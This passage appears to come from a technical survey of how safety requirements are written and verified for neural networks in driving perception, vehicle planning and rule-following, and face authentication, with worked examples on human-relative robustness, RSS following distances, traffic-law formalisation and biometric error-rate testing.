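People are the usual standard for driving, and one can measure what they see. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) requires that a change to an image that does not affect people's answers should not affect the network's answers.

This requires a measure of change that fits human vision, which pixel distance does not. The score used, Δv, is 1 minus a published estimate of how much of the original image's visual information survives. It is 0 for changes that are invisible or improve the image, and close to 1 when hardly anything recognisable is left.

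About 2,000 people then looked at images for a fifth of a second each and chose "car" or "not car". The images had undergone one of eight changes, including frost, blur and altered contrast. For frost, people recognised cars as accurately as in the original images up to a Δv of 0.84, and their answers stayed equally consistent up to 0.91. This gives two requirements for frost:

- The network's accuracy on frosted images with Δv ≤ 0.84 is at least its accuracy on the originals.
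- On frosted images with Δv ≤ 0.91, the network keeps its original answer at least as often as on images with barely any frost.

The second requirement needs no labels, because it compares the network only with itself. Both requirements concern averages over many images, so Hu and colleagues estimate them by testing rather than prove them. The first can hold even for a very poor network. In their small example, a classifier meets it by getting a third of the images right both before and after brightening, with one of three originals and two of six brightened versions correct.

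None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but a classifier could fail with little or no loss of accuracy. With frost, the accuracy of the widely used ResNet50 fell from 99.6% to 99.1%. With random noise, its estimated drop was 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61, so there may have been no drop at all. A classifier passes only if the results show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirements, so one that was exactly as accurate on altered images as on the originals would fail about 95% of the time. Some of the drops were clearly real, though. The accuracy of one classifier for the small CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

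*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 14 kinds of change, each ranging from the untouched image to one in which nothing is visible. It found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier tests had shown. It also found that some kinds of change affect people similarly, which could reduce the number of experiments needed.

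The thresholds apply only to one task and one type of image. For CIFAR-10, for example, the limit for frost is 0.61 instead of 0.84. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians and images from its own cameras, and decide which changes to include. Hu and colleagues started from a checklist of 1,470 computer-vision hazards, considered 954 of them relevant to changes in a single image, and tested eight changes. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) warns that writing requirements for every way a sensor can degrade leads to "unmanageable complexity and inevitable gaps". It proposes that experts choose the changes that matter within the operational design domain.

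Matching what a person can recognize in an image shown for a fifth of a second is also a modest standard. In fog too thick for people to make out a pedestrian, the property requires nothing of the network, though the car must still avoid the pedestrian. A human driver would slow down, but a requirement to slow down applies to the whole car rather than to the network.

### Consistency from frame to frame

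In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Several of its sensors had detected her, but the software did not settle on a single class for her and so could not predict her path. Hekmatnejad and colleagues take from this a requirement that mentions no pixels. Every new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. The second part is:

G for every object o, if o has class c now, then o has class c in every later frame in which it appears

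where G again means "always". Signal temporal logic, the usual language for measured quantities over time, is awkward here because it works with a fixed set of signals, while the number of objects changes from frame to frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, in which a formula can refer to all objects in a frame, remember an earlier frame and compare the boxes the detector draws around objects.

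They tried it on six frames of street video from KITTI, a public driving dataset, processed by a detector called SqueezeDet. One of the objects is a cyclist:

| Time (seconds) | Class of object 2 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Cyclist | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | Cyclist | 0.57 |
| 0.08 | Pedestrian | 0.65 |
| 0.12 | Cyclist | 0.59 |
| 0.16 | Pedestrian | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | Cyclist | 0.62 |

At 0.08 seconds the class changes although the box has hardly moved, which breaks the property. Judging by the published coordinates, the cyclist's box also vanishes for one frame at 0.16 seconds, and its number passes to a smaller box in the same place, labelled "pedestrian", which is probably the rider. If the property is too strict, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring the right class in only four of every five frames. These frames would fail that version too, because "cyclist" appears in only three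 of any five consecutive frames.

The logic can also express that an object must not jump across the image, or that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point. Many such checks work on unlabelled video, and they can also find mistakes in labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran a check on KITTI's annotations and found inconsistent ones, such as a car marked "partly occluded" in one frame and "largely occluded" in the next.

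So far, the tools check these properties on particular sequences of frames, and do not prove them for all sequences. The advantage is that a car could run the checks while driving. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a monitor for this purpose and connected it to a driving simulator. One of their properties is:

if an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is not near the edge of the image, then it was already present in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7

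Checking it took 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and about half a millisecond with ten. The time can grow exponentially with the number of objects a formula compares, but a camera that takes 25 frames a second leaves 40 milliseconds to check each frame.

This property can cause a false alarm when detection matters most. In one test scenario that Balakrishnan and colleagues simulated, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. If the detector first recognises such a person in the middle of the image with high confidence, it has worked correctly but violated the property.

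Missed objects are the bigger problem. A network that detects nothing in any frame satisfies a property that begins "for every detected object", because the property then applies to no objects. The checks can reveal that a detected cyclist vanished for a frame, but not that a second cyclist was never detected. They also rely on the tracker, which decides which boxes in successive frames belong to the same object. In the KITTI example, Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned the object numbers by hand, and some still ended up on the wrong objects.

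### Working back from the vehicle's safety

To write a *perception contract*, engineers start from the vehicle's safety requirement and calculate how large the camera network's error can be before the vehicle violates it. This approach suits aircraft that taxi or land by camera, because their networks estimate position, and position error can be measured numerically.

Take a simplified aircraft that rolls along a taxiway and must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. It is p metres to the right of the line, and the network estimates this distance as f(x) from the camera image x. Once a second, the controller corrects half of the estimated distance, while wind and uneven ground push the aircraft sideways by some amount w of at most 1 metre:

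new p = p − f(x)/2 + w

If the estimate is wrong by at most E metres, then the new distance from the line is at most |p|/2 + E/2 + 1. For an aircraft that starts within 5 metres, this is at most 3.5 + E/2, which stays within the limit if E is at most 3. The contract is therefore:

for every p between −5 and 5, and every image x that the camera could record there, |f(x) − p| ≤ 3

Three metres is a large error to allow in a position on a taxiway, so the network may not need to be very accurate. The calculation also shows which errors matter. When the aircraft is 5 metres to the right, any estimate between 2 and 18 metres keeps it within the limit. An estimate of 15 is harmless even though it is wrong by 10 metres, while an estimate of 1 is wrong by only 4 and could take the aircraft off the taxiway. A network's average error would not distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones.

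For a landing, the permitted error would have to shrink as the aircraft nears the runway. An aircraft several kilometres away has time to correct a sideways error of 20 metres, but one about to touch down does not. Sideways position also becomes easier to estimate at the same rate, because the sideways error produced by a given angular error is proportional to distance. An error of 0.1 degrees in the direction of the runway corresponds to about 5 metres at 3 kilometres and half a metre at 300 metres.

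Control engineers can prove, without any images, that the aircraft is safe with any network that satisfies the contract. Somebody must then show that the actual network satisfies it, which is still hard because the set of images that the camera could record at a given position has no formula either. In 2021, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues addressed this problem for a taxiing aircraft with a generative model that turns the aircraft's position into a plausible runway image. The verifier could then treat the generative model and the network as a single function of the position, and check the closed loop.

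Detection needs a different kind of contract, because a detector either finds an object or does not. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) treats an aircraft that uses a camera to spot other aircraft. No detector could find all of them, since a distant aircraft covers only a few pixels. The method therefore describes the detector by its horizontal field of view and two other numbers, which apparently determine how the chance of detection depends on the other aircraft's position. It then estimates which combinations of the three make the whole system safe enough. This simplified description was deliberately pessimistic and led to more near mid-air collisions in simulation, but it preserved the trends in safety. Designers could use such a result to decide whether a wider view is worth a shorter range. However, because the requirement is a probability,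 a detector could meet it and still miss one particular type of aircraft every time.

### What each approach takes on trust

| Approach | What replaces "a pedestrian is ahead" | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator settings | The settings place a pedestrian there | The simulator's images match those of a real camera, and its settings cover what happens on roads |
| Specification network | A second network recognises a pedestrian | The second network is accurate and does not share the first one's errors |
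| Generative model | The internal variables lie in a certain region | The model can produce what the camera will record, and the region has the right label |
| Human observers | People still give the same answers after the image changes | The test images resemble the road, and human vision is good enough |
| Perception logic | The network reported a pedestrian in other frames | The network detected the pedestrian at all, and the tracker kept objects apart |
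| Perception contract | The true position of the vehicle or object | The models of the vehicle and its controller are right, and one of the other approaches connects images to positions |

Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. Engineers can test a simulator by recreating a recorded street scene and comparing the two images, and they can repeat an experiment with human observers. Finding out what a specification network or a generative model failed to learn is harder, because it requires examples of what was missing from the training data.

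The approaches can also complement one another. A contract could set the permitted error, a simulator could supply the images for a proof, and a monitor could check for consistency while the car drives. But if the simulator cannot draw a person lying in the road and the network never detects one, the proof still succeeds and the monitor raises no alarm, so the car does not brake.

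## How are rules of safe driving made into properties?

The braking specification of Seshia and colleagues requires a moving car to stay more than a distance Δ from any object:

G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, object) > Δ]

Because the rule is written in signal temporal logic, a program can check whether a recorded drive followed it and by what margin. If the required distance Δ is 2 metres and the car, while moving, came no closer than 2.4 metres to anything, it followed the rule with a margin of 0.4 metres.

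The formula doesn't settle how large Δ should be or what counts as an object. If Δ is 2 metres, a car breaks the rule by driving past parked cars. With a Δ of half a metre, it can follow a lorry at 108 km/h with a gap of one metre without breaking the rule. A sensible Δ has to depend on the speeds and on where the object is. "Object" could also include kerbs, pigeons and plastic bags, so somebody has to list which things count, and the camera network then has to detect them.

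Another driver can also make your car break the rule through no fault of yours, for example by cutting in one metre ahead of you. A verifier that lets the other cars move freely would find such a counterexample for every controller, even a perfect one.

### The following distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is an attempt to settle both Δ and the question of fault. Three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They estimate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it causes at most one fatality per billion hours, and the count would restart after every change to the planning software.

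The safe following distance is calculated for a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes at a_front. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at a_acc, and then brakes at a_rear or harder.

1. While responding, the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a_acc·ρ.
2. It then needs another (v_r + a_acc·ρ)² / (2·a_rear) to stop.
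3. The front car stops after v_f² / (2·a_front).

RSS assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear car. Once the two speeds are equal, the rear car is therefore the faster one until both have stopped. This means the gap is smallest either at the very start or at the end, and it is enough to require that some gap remains at the end:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)² / (2·a_rear) − v_f² / (2·a_front)

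If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Now let both cars drive at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² by the front car. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², then

d = 30 + 1.5 + 33²/8 − 30²/16 ≈ 111 metres

The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Safe distance | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
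| As above | 111 m | 3.7 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 66 m | 2.2 |
| Response takes 0.5 seconds | 83 m | 2.8 |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 86 m | 2.9 |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 123 m | 4.1 |
| Front car stops instantly | 168 m | 5.6 |

The formula is exact, but its result depends on values that someone has to choose. If the front car brakes harder than a_front, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. Setting a_front very high rules this out, but the rear car then has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the values, perhaps different ones for robots and humans, and for dry and icy roads.

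The distance can replace Δ in a temporal-logic formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the distance to define danger in motorway scenarios from an international standard.

### Who has to brake

In RSS, a situation is *dangerous* if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The *proper response* depends on which of the two safe distances was lost last. If the cars were already in the same lane and the gap shrank, the rear car must brake. If they were driving almost side by side and one drifted towards the other, the drifting car must stop its sideways movement. A driver who cuts in recklessly is therefore responsible for the danger. The emergency-braking formula could not express this responsibility.

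A proof by induction shows that a car that responds properly never hits the car in front. If the gap is safe now, then before any collision there must be a first moment when it stops being safe, and at that moment the rear car still has the full distance d. By the calculation above, braking from then on either restores the gap or stops the car in time. The argument then repeats from the new safe state. As with the safeable advisories for aircraft, it is enough to check each moment, without predicting the whole drive.

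Cars that approach each other head-on in one lane must both brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder. If each is travelling at 30 m/s and they brake at 4 and 6 m/s², with the other values as before, they need a gap of about 290 metres to avoid a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models both cases formally and states a safety theorem for each.

When several cars are nearby, a car following RSS calculates the highest acceleration that each one allows and takes the lowest. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, list checking only one other vehicle at a time as a limitation of RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this deliberately, because if the front car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, it could face contradictory duties, and the proof would have to treat all the vehicles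 together. They prove that no cars collide on a road whose lanes all run parallel if every car responds properly.

### Traffic law in temporal logic

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. It leaves out most of the traffic code. Esterle and colleagues formalised part of the German code, for motorways and similar roads, by writing each rule as

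G [premise ⇒ conclusion]

The premise describes when the rule applies and includes each exception as a negated condition. For example, the ban on passing on the right does not apply in dense traffic, in lanes that branch off or in acceleration lanes. In built-up areas, it applies only on motorways. The conclusion forbids a sequence in which a car is behind another, then to its right, then in front of it.

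Many terms in traffic law are vague. The law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. A court has set this difference at 10 km/h for lorries, and Esterle and colleagues use the same figure for cars because no other figure exists. The law does not define "overtaking" either, and courts have decided that it includes merely passing. Esterle and colleagues had no usable number for "dense traffic", so they chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

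Some rules also conflict. Traffic on a motorway has the right of way over joining traffic, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let drivers from the ending lane in one by one. The German code does not say that this "zipper merge" is an exception to the right of way. If both rules apply, the merging driver and the driver in the continuing lane must each wait for the other. After a crash, courts often divide the blame.

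*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes *rulebooks*, which rank the rules so that a car can break a minor one to keep a major one. For instance, a car may cross a lane marking to avoid a collision. The ranking is hard to get right. Suppose a broken-down van blocks a lane next to a solid line. If "do not cross solid lines" ranks above "make progress", the car waits behind the van indefinitely. If the order is reversed, the car may cross solid lines whenever that saves time. Engineers would probably have to add an exception for blocked lanes, although the ranking was supposed to reduce the need for exceptions.

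Giving rules priorities also changes the kind of property. A single drive is enough to determine whether "the car never crosses a solid line" is true of it, but "the car breaks the rules no more than necessary" requires comparing what the car did with every other manoeuvre that was available.

### How often human drivers break the rules

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues worked from the German traffic code, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first wrote each rule in precise everyday language, so that lawyers could check it, and then turned it into a formula. Under their distance rule, a driver has three seconds to restore the gap after another car cuts in.

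They then checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, nearly all from a set of drone recordings of German motorways:

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| No unnecessary hard braking | 94.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| Not obstructing the flow of traffic | 99.8% |
| Not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| All evaluated rules | 36.6% |

Very few drivers broke more than one rule. The failure rates for the separate rules add up to 65.3% of vehicles, only slightly more than the 63.4% that broke at least one. Perhaps a driver stuck close behind another car has little opportunity to speed.

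The distance rule was also lenient. It assumes an automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s², so two cars at 108 km/h need a gap of only about 11 metres (calculated from the published values), a tenth of the 111 metres in the worked example. More than a third of the drivers still failed it. The required gap grows quickly when the rear car is faster, which may explain many of these failures.

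Esterle and colleagues assumed a reaction time of one second. They found that drivers were too close about 8% of the time at a German merging site and about 4% of the time at a Chinese one. At both sites, roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the car behind. About 1% of the German vehicles and over 2% of the Chinese ones broke the zipper rule.

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, reports that about 90% of vehicles at two German intersections kept the stop-line rule. This figure is low, since most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule. Many drivers rolled slowly across the line or stopped just beyond it. The formula requires a standstill of three seconds, a duration the researchers chose, so a driver who stops for two seconds also violates it.

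A violation alone is not enough to tell whether the driver or the formula is at fault, as with property 2 of ACAS Xu. Esterle and colleagues used the recordings partly to find mistakes in their definitions, and they would take a violation rate near 100% as a sign of an error in the formula. A rate of 37% is much harder to interpret. Whichever is at fault, a network that learns to drive by imitating people will probably pick up their habits, including illegal ones.

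### Rules as properties of the network

An early attempt to prove a driving rule for a network dates from 2017. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, studied a network that suggests motorway manoeuvres. It has 84 inputs, which describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. Its output is a probability distribution over sideways speed and acceleration. The property was:

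if there is a vehicle on the left, then the mean suggested speed to the left stays below a threshold

The precondition is easy to write because the input already contains the positions of the other vehicles. Cheng and colleagues first made sure that the training data contained no examples of the forbidden behaviour. They then trained several networks of different sizes on the same data and computed the highest leftward speed each could suggest with a vehicle on the left:

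| Hidden units | Highest speed to the left | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | Not found, but never above 3 m/s | 3.1 hours |

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side. Moving sideways at 0.47 metres per second, it reaches the line in nearly two seconds, but at 2.11 metres per second it takes only 0.4 seconds. Clean training data were therefore not enough to make a network safe, and a proof for one network does not apply to another trained on the same data. The property also concerns a single suggestion, so proving it does not show whether the car would hit anything.

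*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) instead analyzes the closed loop of the network and the robot it controls. The robot steers by lidar, and the method computes the starting states from which the robot never hits an obstacle. This avoids the problem of describing images, because a lidar reading is just the distance to the nearest obstacle along each beam, which geometry gives exactly. The method only works if the shape and position of every obstacle are known in advance and no obstacle moves, so it suits a warehouse better than a street.

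### Rules in training

Engineers can also add the rules to the training objective, so that training penalizes the network for breaking them. This requires turning each logical rule into a number. For example, a network might break the rule that a traffic light is not both red and green by assigning 90% confidence to "red" and 60% to "green". One common method takes the smaller value, 0.6, as the degree to which the network predicts both, and training then reduces this number. In one case that Manas and colleagues describe, such constraints improved a detector's average precision by up to 3.95% when only a fifth of the training data had labels.

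The other option is to train on examples that obey the rules. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) wrote automatic checkers for 34 traffic signs and tested 17 planners in simulated traffic. A planner passed a scene if it obeyed the sign and reached its destination. Standard planners passed only 2.9–9.0% of scenes.

These figures make the planners look worse than they are, since the standard planners had no explicit access to the rules. The scenes were also designed to provoke violations, for example by making the forbidden road the shortest route. But the task was easier in one respect, because the planners did not have to recognise anything in camera images.

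Smirnova and colleagues then forced the planners to comply by constraining their actions near signs, for example with hard braking before a stop line. They used about 37,000 successful drives collected this way to retrain one planner, PlanT-2, which also received the signs as input. Its pass rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%, but it still failed in more than a quarter of the scenes.

### Checking the planner while it drives

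A separate program can check every command before the car carries it out. If the network outputs a command to accelerate when RSS requires braking, the program makes the car brake instead. The property "every executed command satisfies RSS" then holds whatever the network outputs, so nobody has to verify the network. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the idea to the *Simplex* architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a more capable one when safety is at risk.

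This matters most for end-to-end driving networks, which turn camera images into a planned path and are far too large for most verifiers. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, finds that public work on these networks mostly improves benchmark scores and offers few formal guarantees. The review predicts that practical systems will need run-time checks. Some researchers are working on proofs for end-to-end steering, as in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026).

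*ROSE-Drive* (2026) has a filter of this kind. It tracks obligations from traffic lights and stop signs between steps, and checks the planned motion against tracked objects and the space that lidar shows to be occupied. The lidar check is useful because it does not depend on recognising the object. If necessary, the filter overrides the driving model by braking or limiting the speed.

Most run-time checks concern distances and speeds, so they miss other mistakes. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) gives the example of a model that misunderstands a direction. A car that turns left instead of right can still keep a safe distance from other road users. Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre described. A mismatch is a useful warning, but a model that wrongly decides to turn left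 and then does so passes the check.

Vague rules are a problem here too. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) warns that a checker interpreting safety rules written in everyday language could itself misread them or hallucinate.

The guarantee also depends on the information available to the checker. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to sensor noise, delays and unpredictable people as the main difficulties, and argues that a monitor must intervene early enough to allow for every delay. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels three metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

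### Objections and replies

One objection is that the rules make cars too cautious. At 108 km/h, the two-second gap that many driving courses teach is 60 metres, and RSS requires nearly twice that for a car with weak brakes. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to fall back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that automated cars react faster and brake better than people, so their parameters can be less strict. This is true on a dry road, and Maierhofer and colleagues arrive at 11 metres this way. But a car that relies on braking at 10 m/s² must detect when the road is too wet to brake that hard.

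RSS defines safety by blame rather than harm, so a car that follows it can still be in a fatal crash if somebody else caused it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that nobody can promise more, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot prevent one of them from steering into it. They also require a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, even when it is not at fault.

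This reply answers much of the objection, but not all of it. An evasive manoeuvre counts as legal only if it respects the car's duties to everyone else, so RSS doesn't require a car to accept a scraped door to avoid killing a cyclist. Courts decide who is to blame, and Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that RSS has no legal basis because it does not derive from national law. Keeping a safe distance also addresses only part of the danger. They report that insufficient distance caused 16.1% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, while mistakes over priority caused 17.6% and turning, reversing or pulling out caused 18.9%.

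*The rules cover only road users the car has detected.* One of the five principles behind RSS is to be careful where visibility is limited, and Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues make this precise by capping the speed so that the car can always stop within its field of view. The cap hardly matters on a motorway with 200 metres of clear view, but on a street lined with parked cars, where a child could step out 10 metres ahead, a car that reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² can drive at no more than about 23 km/h. Many drivers would find that too slow, so the people who set the rule must decide how likely a hidden child has to be before the car slows down. The intersection rules don't address this problem, because they assume a clear view and no pedestrians or cyclists.

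A car can also fail to detect someone in plain sight. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent systems to detect every object. If each system misses something dangerous once in about 30,000 hours, both miss it together about once in a billion hours, and engineers can measure the separate rates with a realistic amount of recorded driving. The calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently. Heavy snow can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time, which makes the true rate of joint misses much higher than the calculated one.

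## What must a face-authentication network guarantee?

A face-authentication system decides whether a new image shows the same person as a stored one. Its properties concern comparisons between images, while those of a car or drone concern paths through time. They are still hard to write because no formula over pixels defines "the same person", just as none defines "pedestrian".

### From an image to a decision

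Grierson, Buchanan and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for the Security and Privacy of Biometric System Constructions*, build biometric verification from two main procedures. If f is the network, d the distance between two embeddings and t a threshold, these are:

- enrol(x): compute the embedding f(x) of the user's image and store it under an identifier.
- verify(id, x′): look up the embedding y stored under id, and accept if d(f(x′), y) ≤ t.

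The network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pulls embeddings of the same person together and pushes embeddings of different people apart. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a user's stored embedding were (0.6, 0.8). A new image of her with embedding (0.8, 0.6) would be 0.28 away, and a stranger's image with embedding (−0.6, 0.8) would be 1.2 away. With a threshold of 1.10, the system would accept her and reject the stranger. The network doesn't need an output class for each user, so a phone can enrol someone who wasn't in the training data.

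Many systems instead measure the angle between embeddings, using cosine similarity. Grierson and colleagues point out that cosine similarity is not a true distance, because it violates the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route). If every embedding has length 1, then d² = 2 − 2cos, so both measures can give the same decision. For example, a distance of at most 1.10 is equivalent to a cosine of at least 0.395.

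It is easy to get the formal requirement wrong. Grierson and colleagues also state the goal as a probability: a new sample must almost always fall within the threshold of the stored embedding. Their formula never says that the sample comes from the enrolled person, and it has no condition for impostors. Taken literally, a system that accepts everybody satisfies it. The ideal requirement has two parts:

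for all x and x′ that show the same person, d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ t

for all x and x′ that show different people, d(f(x), f(x′)) > t

Both are hyperproperties, because each compares two runs of the network.

### Why "no two different people ever match" fails

Identical twins are a counterexample to the requirement that the network must not match different people. Photographs of two twins taken on the same day can be more alike than two photographs of one person taken twenty years apart, so a threshold loose enough to accept a user after twenty years of ageing will also accept the user's twin. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies login devices under its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which recommend leaving identical twins out of the test group.

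The problem remains even if twins are excluded, because lighting, pose, glasses and age all increase the distance between two images of one person, and some unrelated people look alike. If one user's old and new photographs are 1.2 apart and two strangers are 1.0 apart, no threshold classifies both pairs correctly. The ideal property is therefore false for practically every usable system. Designers learn nothing from a proof that it is false, because they need to know how often the system makes each kind of mistake.

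### Two error rates and one threshold

The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that it rejects. (FIDO calls them the false accept and false reject rates, and counts whole login transactions, which may include several attempts.) The requirement then becomes a pair of probabilities:

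P(d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ t, given different people) ≤ α

P(d(f(x), f(x′)) > t, given the same person) ≤ β

A system needs both limits. One that rejects everyone has no false matches, and one that accepts everyone has no false non-matches.

The threshold trades one error for the other. As an invented example, let the distances between different people follow a bell curve with mean 1.40 and standard deviation 0.08, and those between images of the same person one with mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.15:

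| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 9.1% |
| 1.05 | 1 in 165,000 | 4.8% |
| 1.10 | 1 in 11,300 | 2.3% |
| 1.15 | 1 in 1,100 | 1.0% |
| 1.20 | 1 in 160 | 0.4% |

Researchers often summarise such a curve by its *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. In the example this is 0.45%, at a threshold of about 1.19. This rate is useful for comparing networks but unsuitable as a security requirement, since one stranger in 220 would get in. Designers normally choose a stricter threshold because a false match can let a stranger into an account, while a false non-match usually means the user has to try again or enter a PIN.

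### The limits that NIST and FIDO set

NIST, the US standards institute, sets limits for federal online services. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) treat signing in separately from identity proofing, which is the check, when someone opens an account, that the applicant is the person on the identity document. FIDO has four levels for login devices:

| Use | False match rate, at most | False non-match rate, at most |
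|---|---|---|
| NIST, signing in | 1 in 10,000 | 5% (recommended) |
| NIST, identity proofing | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| FIDO, levels 1 and 2 | 1 in 100 | 7% |
| FIDO, levels 1+ and 2+ | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

At levels 1 and 2, the laboratory tests only 25 people, and the manufacturer must support a rate of 1 in 10,000 with its own data. One passage of the FIDO text contradicts this table, giving level 1+ a limit of 1 in 100 and level 2 a limit of 1 in 10,000. This is probably an editing mistake, because the summary of levels and the section on test sizes both agree with the table, and a test with 25 people could not establish a rate of 1 in 10,000.

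The limits apply to a single comparison or transaction, but an impostor may try again. NIST allows up to 100 consecutive failures if the system also detects fake faces, with delays after the first ten. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an impostor would have about a 1% chance of getting in within 100 attempts. But attempts aren't independent, because each one compares the same two faces. Most impostors therefore gain little by repeating, though a relative who looks like the user may get in on the first attempt. To get past the second factor that NIST requires, the relative would need a physical device such as the user's phone.

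An impostor who doesn't mind whose account he enters is much more likely to succeed than one who targets a particular person. In *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security*, Durbet and Lafourcade (2024) conclude that current systems are not accurate enough to resist such untargeted attacks, even in small databases. With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and independent comparisons, a random face matches at least one of 1,000 enrolled people 9.5% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 people 63% of the time. A match between some two enrolled people is even more likely, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. By the birthday problem, a database of only 119 people is more likely than not to contain such a pair. This matters for a service that searches all its users for a match, but much less for a phone with one enrolled user.

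### How many comparisons does a test need?

Suppose a laboratory makes n independent comparisons between different people and sees no false match. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, this chance must be no more than 5% when p is 1 in 10,000:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

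About 30,000 comparisons without an error are therefore enough. This follows from the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n comparisons without an error. FIDO's stricter levels require 245 people, who form 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs. FIDO asks for only 80% confidence, which lowers the limit to 1.61/n. At that confidence 180 people would be enough, but FIDO keeps the larger group as a margin.

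Academic test sets can be much too small to confirm a low false match rate. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, notes that Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark, has only 3,000 pairs of different people. A network with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce an average of 0.3 false matches on those pairs, and finding none supports only an upper limit of 1 in 1,000. Marshalkin, who works for a company that sells identity checks, reports that a leading open face network wrongly rejects under 1% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. On that benchmark, that false match rate depends on a handful of pairs at most.

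Requiring a test with no false matches is also harsh. A system with a true false-match rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would still produce at least one false match in 30,000 comparisons about 78% of the time. FIDO therefore allows some errors if there are more comparisons. In its simulation, 245 people made five login attempts each, and the laboratory compared every attempt with the other 244 people, which gave 298,900 comparisons. A system could make up to 23 errors and still meet the limit with 80% confidence, or up to 17 with 95% confidence.

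### Pairs that share people

The rule of three assumes independent comparisons, but FIDO's 29,890 pairs are not independent because each person appears in 244 of them. Specialists call a person a "wolf" if their face matches an unusually large number of others.

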